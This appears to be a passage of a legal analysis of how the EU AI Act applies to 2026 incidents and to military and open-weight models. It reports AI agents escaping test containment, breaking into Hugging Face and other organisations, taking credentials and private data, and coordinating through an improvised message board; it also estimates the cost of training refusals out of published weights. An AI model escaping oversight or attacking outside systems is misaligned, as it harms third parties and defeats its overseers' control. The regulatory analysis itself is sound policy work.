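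The internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role and carried out the main chain of intrusions at Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did less, but one ran code on a Hugging Face production server and obtained temporary credentials, and others copied rows from private datasets.

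### The Anthropic and RubyGems incidents

Anthropic had a similar problem the same summer. The company said that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Whether the Act covers that incident depends first on whether the model was already on the EU market at the time.

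The incident at RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, became public only because independent security researchers reported it in September. They said OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempt. In another case, OpenAI agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

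### Applying the order of questions

For the Hugging Face intrusion, the six questions produce different answers for the two models:

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal-only research model |
|---|---|---|
| Model or system? | A model inside agents, which are systems | The same |
| Who is the provider? | OpenAI | Nobody, on the literal definition |
| Which trigger? | Placing on the market | No clear one |
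| Link to the EU? | EU customers | Only the effects of the attack |
| Exclusion? | The pre-market exclusion ends with the first EU supply | Probably the pre-market exclusion |
| Duty? | Article 55, if it is a systemic-risk model | Probably none |

#### The released model

OpenAI stresses that the GPT-5.6 agents in the test differed from the product it sells because they ran with reduced safeguards and without the filters that block dangerous requests. They were therefore a different *system*, but GPT-5.6 Sol is still the same *model* under the Guidelines' same-model rule, since removing a filter changes even less than fine-tuning does.

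The pre-market exclusion stopped covering tests of GPT-5.6 Sol once OpenAI had supplied the model to a European customer, however well OpenAI had sealed the test environment. In August OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as commercially available, but an investigator would still need the date of the first European supply. The exclusion does not apply if that supply came before the attack on Hugging Face. If it came afterwards, OpenAI can argue that both models were still in pre-market testing.

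#### The internal-only model

OpenAI's position is much stronger here. It had not supplied the model to anyone, so on the literal definition it was not the model's provider. The argument that internal use can place a model on the market is weak on these facts, because it requires staff in the EU to be using a finished system for its intended purpose. A few researchers working with a prototype are about as clear a case as possible for the research and prototyping exception.

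The AI Office's best reply would be that the internal-only model and GPT-5.6 Sol are a single model, which is already on the market. The Guidelines support that reading if the two share a pre-training run, but the argument fails if OpenAI trained the internal-only model from scratch. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not establish whether they share a run.

The same question arises for a second unreleased model, whose agents regained administrator access inside OpenAI on 19 July. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as Astra, then its next planned release, but calls it distinct because its post-training was different. Under the same-model rule, the two count as one model despite different post-training if they share a pre-training run, and the July events are then part of Astra's history. The exclusion probably still covered the test, since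 Astra was unreleased at the time. But if Article 55 requires a provider to account for risks that arose during training, the file for Astra's European release should cover the July events too.

#### The link to Europe

Article 2 does not list harm in Europe among its links to the EU. The nearest link is the rule on output used in the Union, but it fits an attack badly. If an agent in California sends commands to a server in Paris, its output has an effect in Paris, though it is a strain to say that anyone there *uses* it. Even if a court accepted that reading, the model duties would not follow.

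Article 3(65) includes a significant impact on the Union market in its definition of systemic risk. That definition helps decide which risks a provider must manage, but it does not make a company a provider if it has placed nothing on the market.

### Whether an escape brings a model under the Act

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, called Europe's existing rules adequate for rogue agents on 9 October, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said that AI must remain under human control and that the Commission was ready to enforce the Act. She did not explain in either statement how the Act applies to a model in testing.

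Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, quotes a Commission official who spoke anonymously to Euronews as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and considered this condition met for Hugging Face. Euronews noted that the platform operates globally and that the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

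Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service.

Scannell is right on that last point, because OpenAI neither supplied the agents to Hugging Face nor intended them to go there. Other laws govern liability for the intrusions.

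The Commission can make a better argument about the exclusion. Article 2(8) excludes only research, testing and development activity, and taking four private code repositories from another company was not part of OpenAI's test. The Commission could add that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that a test on someone else's live servers is not a simulation. OpenAI would answer that the Act defines real-world testing by its aim, and that OpenAI had aimed to keep the agents contained. Even if the Commission won, removing the exclusion would create no duty unless the model were on the market, so the argument is of little use against the internal-only model.

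The official's statement makes more sense for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the Act already applied to that model because OpenAI was selling it in Europe, the Commission doesn't need the escape to bring the model into scope. It can treat the escape as a reason to investigate and otherwise leave laboratories' tests alone. On that reading, the statement describes an enforcement policy, and Scannell's objection mostly doesn't apply, because it concerns models that have not yet been released. However, Euronews reported that both incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. The AI Office should check whether that is true of GPT-5.6 Sol before it argues about the law.

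According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans have also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The word "development" in Article 55 gives this theory some support, and the theory makes the May and June warnings central. The AI Office could ask what OpenAI wrote about tests with the safeguards removed in its risk assessment for GPT-5.6 Sol, and whether it revised that assessment after 27 June. The theory is far weaker if it has to rest on the internal-only model alone.

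### The duty to report serious incidents

A report under Article 55(1)(c) goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, and must cover the incident and possible corrective measures. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

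The duty depends on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which includes harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague, and that industry has widely criticised this.

The mention of a *system* is no great obstacle here, because an agent with tools is one. The harder question is which kind of harm the agents caused:

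- **Death or serious harm to health.** There is no sign of either.
- **Disruption of critical infrastructure.** This must be both serious and irreversible. Even if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, a platform that can replace its credentials and rebuild its servers has probably not suffered irreversible disruption.
- **Breach of fundamental-rights law.** This could apply if the agents obtained personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Private datasets may well contain some.
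- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** This is the most natural category, but the Act does not define "property". A court could include compromised servers and stolen code, or could limit the term to physical damage and financial loss.

The definition therefore fits the worst known escape of 2026 less well than one would expect. It also requires actual harm, so it leaves out near misses. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents had reached the internet, which the AI Office would surely have wanted to know. But unless the agents caused serious harm that day, OpenAI had nothing to report under Article 55(1)(c).

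The Code of Practice is more specific. Its ninth commitment requires a company to send an initial report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

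The five-day category matters here because it covers cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not mention. OpenAI has signed the Code and linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so its initial report was due by 25 July under the Code's timetable. A company that had not signed could dispute the meaning of "property" in Article 3(49) before reporting.

Providers have little to lose by reporting in a doubtful case. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission has published a template for these reports and makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Filing also should not count as accepting that the Act applies, provided the company says it is reporting as a precaution.

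### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but it is disputed whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says the Act may not have required the report.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI did not report the use of the German-language website either. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly and reporting only the most serious cases.

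Euractiv's article presents the missing RubyGems report as a failure to comply with EU rules, but acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. On OpenAI's account, its agents did nothing harmful and there was no incident to report. Even on the researchers' account, an attempt to exploit a flaw is not enough by itself, because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. The website incident comes closer to qualifying, since the owner lost control of part of the site for a time. That was certainly an intrusion, but it is hard to call it serious harm to property.

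A narrow reading can therefore be lawful and still leave the AI Office badly informed. The Commission's scientific panel told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. That may be partly because companies break the rule, and it may also be because the rule requires so little.

### Why a later escape may not be reportable

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. On the facts OpenAI has published, the difference is that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was selling, took part in this attack. OpenAI was therefore plainly a provider with reporting duties, and one of its regulated models was involved.

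That was almost accidental, because OpenAI happened to run the same hacking tests on both models at the same time. If it had tested only the internal-only model that week, Hugging Face could have suffered most of the same damage, and OpenAI could have said that the incident involved no model within the Act. When OpenAI published its report in August, Constantin noted that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the model that did most of the hacking.

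OpenAI could still try to separate GPT-5.6 Sol's actions from the other model's. According to its technical report, GPT-5.6 agents used exposed credentials, ran code on one worker and copied a small number of rows. Those actions alone may not amount to *serious* harm. The AI Office could reply by pointing to the words "directly or indirectly". GPT-5.6 agents took part in the same message board where the attackers shared their findings, and it would be artificial to divide the harm from a joint attack according to which agent took which file.

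Suppose only an unreleased model escapes next time. If its developer made it by further training a model already on sale in Europe, the same-model rule probably makes the incident reportable. If the developer started with a fresh pre-training run, whether the incident is reportable depends on how a court reads Article 55(1)(c).

That provision requires "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to report serious incidents, but does not expressly say that a marketed model must have caused them. The AI Office could argue that a company that already sells one such model must report a serious incident caused by any of its models. This reading would serve the rule's purpose. But the other duties in Article 55 concern systemic-risk models, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes unreleased research models. A court might accept the AI Office's argument, but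 a company could reasonably reject it.

The clearest gap is in the Act's coverage of laboratories that sell nothing in Europe. If such a laboratory's unreleased model broke into a hospital network in Vienna, Article 55(1)(c) would not require the laboratory to tell the AI Office, because it would not be a provider under the Act. Other laws might require the hospital to report the attack, but the hospital might not know that an AI agent was responsible.

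### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had asked questions and had made no public finding that either company broke the Act.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the authorities, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

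Virkkunen described the first requests on 9 October, in remarks to the scientific panel. She discussed them again in Dublin, without naming any company. The requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. Euronews then named OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that both had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the AI Office had found these insufficient.

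Stanciuc dates the requests about the two companies' incidents to October, so they may be separate from the August round. The Commission asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations. The second question suggests that the Commission is gathering evidence on whether the incidents met its own condition, an effect on the EU market.

A provider that refuses a request of this kind, or gives misleading information in reply, risks a fine for that alone. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Virkkunen had said information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. OpenAI could object that it is not the provider of the internal-only model and owes no answers about it. But it would find it hard to give a complete answer about GPT-5.6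 Sol without covering the other model, because the two shared a test environment and took part in the same attack.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Even after opening proceedings, the Commission would still have to establish a breach by showing that a duty applied to a particular model, that the company failed to meet it, and that the failure was at least negligent.

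It would also have to deal with the dates, because both the missed warnings and the attack on Hugging Face came before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. OpenAI can argue that the Commission may not penalise conduct that was complete before the penalty existed. A failure that continued into August is easier to punish. If OpenAI's risk assessment for GPT-5.6 Sol was still inadequate on 3 August, the Commission can rely on that day and the ones after it. The same applies to a missing incident report, so the unreported RubyGems incident could in theory expose OpenAI to a fine more easily than the Hugging Face attack, which it did report. But the Commission would first have to prove that whatever the agents did at RubyGems in May caused serious harm.

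## Deciding whether the military and national-security exclusion applies

A company that sells an AI system in Europe loses the pre-market exclusion, but it still has no duties under the Act if the system serves only military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion, in Article 2(3), has no time limit. It is hard to apply mainly because of the word "exclusively" and because it mentions AI systems but not models.

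### What Article 2(3) exempts

In Hannes Snellman's copy of the article, the main rule exempts AI systems "where and in so far" someone supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", with or without modifying them. The type of entity makes no difference, so a private firm that analyses drone footage for an army has the same exemption as the army. The article also exempts foreign systems whose output is used in the Union only for those purposes. The Act does not affect the member states' powers over national security.

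The words "where and in so far" make the exemption depend on the particular supply or use of a system, not on what it was designed for. A translation app for tourists is exempt while a regiment uses it to read captured documents, and a battlefield surveillance tool loses its exemption when a city's police use it at a football match. Two official summaries blur this by describing exempt systems as "exclusively designed" (the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page) or "developed exclusively" (the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions*) for military or national-security purposes.

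The summaries are closer to the Commission's original proposal, which exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), quotes that wording and proposes an amendment to clarify it. The final Act also exempts national security, which covers the work of intelligence services. This part of the exclusion is more contentious because that work often overlaps with policing.

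### The treaty and the Court of Justice

*Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) bases the whole exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. For military uses, it adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

Governments have relied on Article 4(2) before and lost. British, French and Belgian laws required telecoms companies to store records of their customers' calls and locations, or to pass them to the security services. When campaigners challenged these laws, several governments argued that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications did not apply because the purpose was national security. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*. According to its *Press Release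 No 123/20* (2020), a law that makes private companies process data for the security services falls within the directive. However, the Court let governments order blanket storage for a limited period, under independent review, when they face a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 2(3) contradicts these judgments. On her reading, the Court confined the national-security exception to what governments do themselves, whereas the AI Act also exempts private companies. She adds that the case law outranks the Act.

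*La Quadrature du Net* itself contains a good reply. In 2006 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an older data protection directive did not cover airlines that sent passenger data to a foreign government. In the 2020 judgment, it distinguished that case by the wording of the two directives. The older directive excluded all security-related processing "regardless of the person carrying out those operations", while the directive on electronic communications had no such broad exclusion. Article 2(3) of the AI Act follows the older directive's model. The Court could therefore accept that the AI Act's exclusion covers private contractors and still examine whether a purpose really is national security. It held in the same judgment that a state cannot escape EU law merely by giving national security as its reason.

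The judgment also defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, above all against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The general risk of crime and unrest, even serious crime, falls under public security, which the AI Act does cover. An intelligence agency that uses a system to find people planning a bomb attack is exempt, but a system for predicting burglaries is very unlikely to be.

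Many cases are less clear. Verfassungsblog points out that EU law defines public security by much the same interests as national security, so the difference is how severe and immediate the threat is. A supplier cannot know how severe or immediate a threat will be when it sells the system. Civil-society groups worry most about border control, because a government could describe almost any surveillance of migrants as national security.

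### Products with two uses

Recital 24 deals with most combinations of military and civilian use:

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells a system only for defence, and only armed forces use it | No | Nobody |
| Police or a company later use the same system | Yes, for that use, even if it is temporary | The police or the company |
| A supplier sells one system for both defence and civilian purposes | Yes, except to an army's own use | The supplier |
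| An army uses a civilian system | Not to the army's use | The supplier, for its civilian sales |

If an army lent police a system that recognises faces in live video, the police could break the law on the first day of the loan. The European Commission lists real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces as a prohibited practice, with limited exceptions, and the ban already applies. From December 2027, the police would also have to ensure the system met the high-risk requirements, which would be difficult if its supplier had written no documentation for civilian authorities or the documentation were secret.

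Lending a civilian system to the military causes fewer problems than the reverse. If a logistics company lends its route-planning software to an army for an exercise, the army's use is exempt, and the ordinary rules apply again once the army returns the software. The words "in so far" in the article limit the exemption to the military use, although the last sentence of Recital 24 could suggest that such use takes a civilian system out of the Act altogether. Under that broader reading, a company could free its product from the Act by giving one copy to an army.

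Whether the exclusion applies depends on the purpose the AI is used for, and a defence ministry has some purposes that are not military. If it uses AI to sort applications for canteen jobs, it is doing what any large employer does. The ministry could argue that everything it does ultimately serves defence, but that would make the word "exclusively" in the exclusion almost meaningless. The exclusion is more likely to cover AI used to recruit fighter pilots.

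Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers with both civilian and military customers to build two versions of their systems, only one of which complies with the Act. Suppliers may instead prefer to sell everyone the compliant version, since armies are free to use it. "Dual-use" has a separate meaning in EU export-control law, which can restrict sales abroad whether or not the AI Act applies.

### What follows for models

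Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt research on "AI systems or AI models", but the military exclusion mentions only systems. Omitting models makes some sense for general-purpose models, which rarely have an exclusively military purpose.

If a developer sells the same model to banks and to a defence ministry, the sale to the banks places the model on the market, so Article 53 applies to the developer in full. Article 55 also applies if the model poses systemic risk. The ministry's own system remains exempt, but the sale to the ministry does not reduce the developer's duties, and it makes some of them harder to perform. For example, the developer must protect a systemic-risk model against theft, but it may not be able to inspect the military servers running a copy.

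Making a separate variant for the ministry usually leads to the same result. Under the Commission's same-model rule, a version the developer fine-tunes on military data still counts as the model the banks use. On a strict reading, the technical documentation and the public summary of training content would then have to cover the military data too. The developer could leave out secret material by relying on the sentence that protects member states' powers over national security, and the AI Office would have little reason to contest the omission.

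The hardest case is a model that a company trains from scratch for one ministry. The ministry is in the Union and pays for the model, so the company seems to have placed it on the market. The pre-market exclusion would then no longer apply, and the military exclusion does not mention models. Read literally, the Act would require the company to publish a summary of training data that may be classified. A court would probably avoid that result, either by relying on the sentence on national powers or by treating the model as part of an exempt system. The second argument is stronger if the company delivers a finished system and never supplies the model separately. If the ministry trains the model itself, it supplies nothing to anyone, so it does not place the model on the market.

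### Claude in the Maven system

The best-known military use of a commercial model has been in the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the software that the US military used to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir, a data company, built Maven to combine drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. An operator selects one, compares the weapons within reach and can order the strike from the same screen.

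Anthropic's Claude is the language model inside Maven. It lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English, and a former Maven official said such models can also find patterns in thousands of detections. Military planners used Maven and Claude together daily, according to a Washington Post story reprinted by The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Wall Street Journal found that US Central Command had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026).

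The exclusion hardly matters for the strikes, because an American force used an American system against targets in Iran and nothing in the reports connects that use to the EU. CSIS reports that NATO allies also use Maven. Because of the exclusion, an allied army in the EU can use it for military purposes without any duties under the Act. If that army let the coastguard use Maven to look for smugglers, the Act would apply to the coastguard's use.

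Olson remarks that Claude, the model behind the strikes, is the same one that helps people write marketing emails. If Anthropic also sells that version in Europe, the model duties apply to it regardless of how the Pentagon uses its copy. But the AI Office would learn very little about the war from those duties, because Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level, and a strike in Iran is not obviously one.

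The duty to report serious incidents would not cover Maven, which is either exempt or has no link to the EU, even though the definition includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly and does not say where they must occur. The developer may also know too little to report anything. An estimated 120 children died when a missile hit an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the campaign. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role Claude had played, if any. He said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

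### Mistral and the French armed forces

A European example raises the questions about models more directly. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris developer. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* reports that the agreement lasts three years and covers data analysis, staff work and operational decisions. Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, adds that Mistral will fine-tune models on defence data and run its products on French infrastructure.

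A tool that helps officers plan an operation is exempt, but the model inside it probably isn't if Mistral made that model by fine-tuning one it also sells to companies. Keeping the tuned version on French military servers protects the data, but it doesn't make the tuned version a separate model under the Commission's rule.

The agreement also covers public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. These bodies also do civilian work. If the hydrographic service used a Mistral system to prepare charts for merchant ships, the Act would apply to that use, although it would impose few duties unless the system were high-risk. The ministry should therefore record what each body does with the tools, because the exclusion depends on how they are used rather than on who signed the contract.

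Arcadia, a French military command system involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, is a simpler case. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that Arcadia failed to win European funding. The system is exempt if only armed forces use it, even though private companies build it. An EU grant would not have changed that. Verfassungsblog notes that systems from EU-funded security research must comply with EU law, but that law includes the exemption in Article 2(3).

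### Whether the exclusion is justified

The legal case for the exclusion is that the member states never gave the EU responsibility for their national security. The exclusion also has a practical justification, because the Act relies on documentation, registration and inspections, and opening an army's targeting software to a civilian regulator would let more people know how it works.

Supporters can also point to humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. These rules apply whatever technology an army uses, and they govern the decision to attack much more directly than a product law could. In the dispute over Iran, for example, *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Iran's ambassador named Maven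 and Claude at the UN Security Council in November and demanded accountability under international law, including individual criminal accountability. Nobody has independently verified his specific allegations.

Critics can answer that humanitarian law has no real equivalent of Article 55. The closest is Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. That duty falls on governments, not developers, and a state might not regard software that recommends targets as a weapon. Article 36 also does not require anyone to find out whether a model can escape its operators' control, or to protect its weights from theft.

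Other law fills only part of the gap. Vogiatzoglou argues that data protection law still applies when security services use data that private companies collected, and that the European Convention on Human Rights binds governments even in matters of national security. Both protect the people a system watches or harms but don't require a developer to test a model before an army uses it. Governments also secured a national-security exception in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which might otherwise have done more.

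In the Maven case, some of the clearest limits on the model came from a contract. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that when Anthropic refused to permit "any lawful use" instead, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which requires defence contractors to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. A developer's terms are a weak substitute for a legal duty if the customer can switch to a competitor with fewer conditions.

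Member states' competence over national security is a good reason for the AI Office not to supervise armies, but a less convincing reason to exempt a private company from any duty to test a powerful model it builds only for armies. Article 2(3) does not prevent a member state from imposing such a duty through national law or its defence contracts.

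## What the Act can do once weights are published

A developer that uploads a model's weights to a public repository, where Europeans can download them, has normally placed the model on the EU market. The European Commission's Guidelines give this as an example.

The Act therefore applies at release but leaves a gap afterwards. If a model sold through an API turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add filters, close accounts or switch the model off. Neither the developer nor the AI Office can do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer.

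### What open-source developers are excused from

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists two exemptions for providers of open-source general-purpose models. Article 53(2) excuses them from writing technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) excuses those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data because, as the European Commission points out, an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about that data.

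Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under the transparency rules. It does not mention models, so a developer cannot use it to avoid the Act's duties for models.

To qualify for the two model exemptions, the developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. It must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limits. The Commission reads these conditions strictly:

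| Compatible with the exemptions | Not compatible |
|---|---|
| Requiring credit, or the same licence for modified versions | Allowing only research or non-commercial use |
| Checking users' identity without unfair discrimination, for example by country of origin | Requiring a further licence above a certain number of users |
| Proportionate bans on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Forbidding users to pass the model on |
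| Selling optional support or premium tools | Selling support without which the model doesn't work |
| Collecting personal data strictly for the model's security | Offering the model only on a platform that charges or shows advertising |

Many models that people call "open" could fail one of these tests. A developer may still publish a model that fails, but has to write the documentation.

Providers of systemic-risk models get neither exemption. Lawmakers justified the exemptions partly on the grounds that open models are more transparent. That transparency can replace some paperwork but not adversarial testing. Outsiders can examine published weights for dangerous abilities, but by then the provider can no longer control who gets the model.

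The boundary of the systemic-risk class therefore matters especially for open models, and it is easy to get wrong. 虎嗅's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that frontier Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters carry the full systemic-risk duties. The Act sets no such parameter threshold. By the Commission's approximation, training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations, less than half the Act's compute threshold. The model would need about 24 trillion tokens to cross that threshold.

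According to the FAQ of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a provider below the threshold is not expected to notify the Commission or meet the safety duties unless the Commission has designated its model. A company that publishes a strong model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have to produce little more than a copyright policy and a training summary.

### Duties before release

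The Act can prevent copies of a model from spreading only before its weights are published. Suppose a developer plans to publish the model from the earlier training example, which has 200 billion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Before the upload, the developer should have notified the Commission, tested the model, and assessed and reduced its systemic risks. If it has signed the Code, it may publish only if it judges those risks acceptable.

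The assessment should assume that someone will remove the safeguards. The European Commission holds anyone who makes very large changes to a model responsible for the result, because it says the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee smaller changes, and training a model to stop refusing requests is among the most predictable. A developer may therefore have to assume that refusals give almost no protection once people can download the model, even if it counts them as protection in an API.

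But the Act does not require the developer to obtain anyone's approval. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can now evaluate models before release. A company with nothing yet on the EU market could argue that it is not a provider, and the Commission would need to settle that dispute before the upload. Stan also reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect.

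The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. That approach suits a model behind an API, where the provider can still fix problems after release. With open weights, the AI Office would have to finish the discussions before release, because a better safeguard agreed later protects only people who choose to download the new version.

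### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, or to restrict supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. It can also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. If the provider offers commitments during discussions before a request, the Commission can make them binding.

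The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, while recall means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer can take down its own download page in minutes, but recalling published weights is harder because the developer usually has no complete list of who holds copies and no way to disable them.

Article 93 also applies only to providers. Someone who copied the weights to another website did not develop the model and is not its provider, and neither is the company that runs the website. The Commission therefore cannot use Article 93 to make either of them delete the copy. The licence may also permit the re-upload. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, grants a right to redistribute that is irrevocable as long as users keep to its terms.

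A recall would still have some effect, but on the users who were least likely to misuse the model. Cloud companies might stop hosting it, banks and public bodies would probably stop using it, and fewer people would come across it by chance.

### Duties of those who modify a model

Under the European Commission's test, someone who changes another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, which roughly means it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

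For the 1.2 × 10^25 model, a third is 4 × 10^24 operations. The same approximation for calculating compute gives these results:

| Modification | Compute | Share of original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training it to stop refusing, on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.0001% | No |
| Adapting it to Dutch medicine, on 50 billion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | 0.5% | No |
| Training it on 4 trillion more tokens | 4.8 × 10^24 | 40% | Yes |

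Ten thousand examples is a generous number for removing refusals. Eight Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed could do the calculations in about 50 minutes, but they would need 32 years to reach the one-third threshold.

The Commission's aim of sparing the hospital in the second row from regulation as an AI developer is reasonable. It chose a relative threshold because the same training takes more compute on a larger model, and it admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold. But the amount of compute used doesn't show whether a modification made the model safer or more dangerous.

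The AI Office could argue that the one-third threshold is only "indicative" and that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. But the European Commission writes in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and specifies the one-third test. It also refuses to let a provider escape the systemic-risk class by pointing to safeguards, reasoning that the underlying risk remains. By that logic, removing the safeguards does not change the model's class. Even if the AI Office won the argument, the new provider might be someone using an anonymous account.

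The rule leaves two further gaps:

- **Chains of modifiers.** If ten groups in turn each add training worth 5% of the original compute, the last version contains 50% more training than the first, but no group has crossed the threshold. The Guidelines do not tell modifiers to add up each other's work.
- **Models just below the systemic-risk threshold.** If someone adds 1.5 × 10^24 operations to a published model that took 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the addition is only a sixth of the original, so the modifier is not a provider under the rough test. The AI Office's best reply is that crossing into the systemic-risk class is a significant change in itself.

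A modifier that crosses the one-third line has limited duties if the original was not a systemic-risk model. It must document its changes and the new training data, and apply a copyright policy to that data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the Article 55 duties.

The rule does not appear to have changed since July 2025. It is in the Guidelines, not the Act, so the Omnibus did not affect it. The Future of Life Institute's overview still gave the one-third figure in August 2026, and the European Commission's publication page has only the original text. The Commission has said that it may revise the threshold as the technology and the market develop.

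### Duties of those who deploy it

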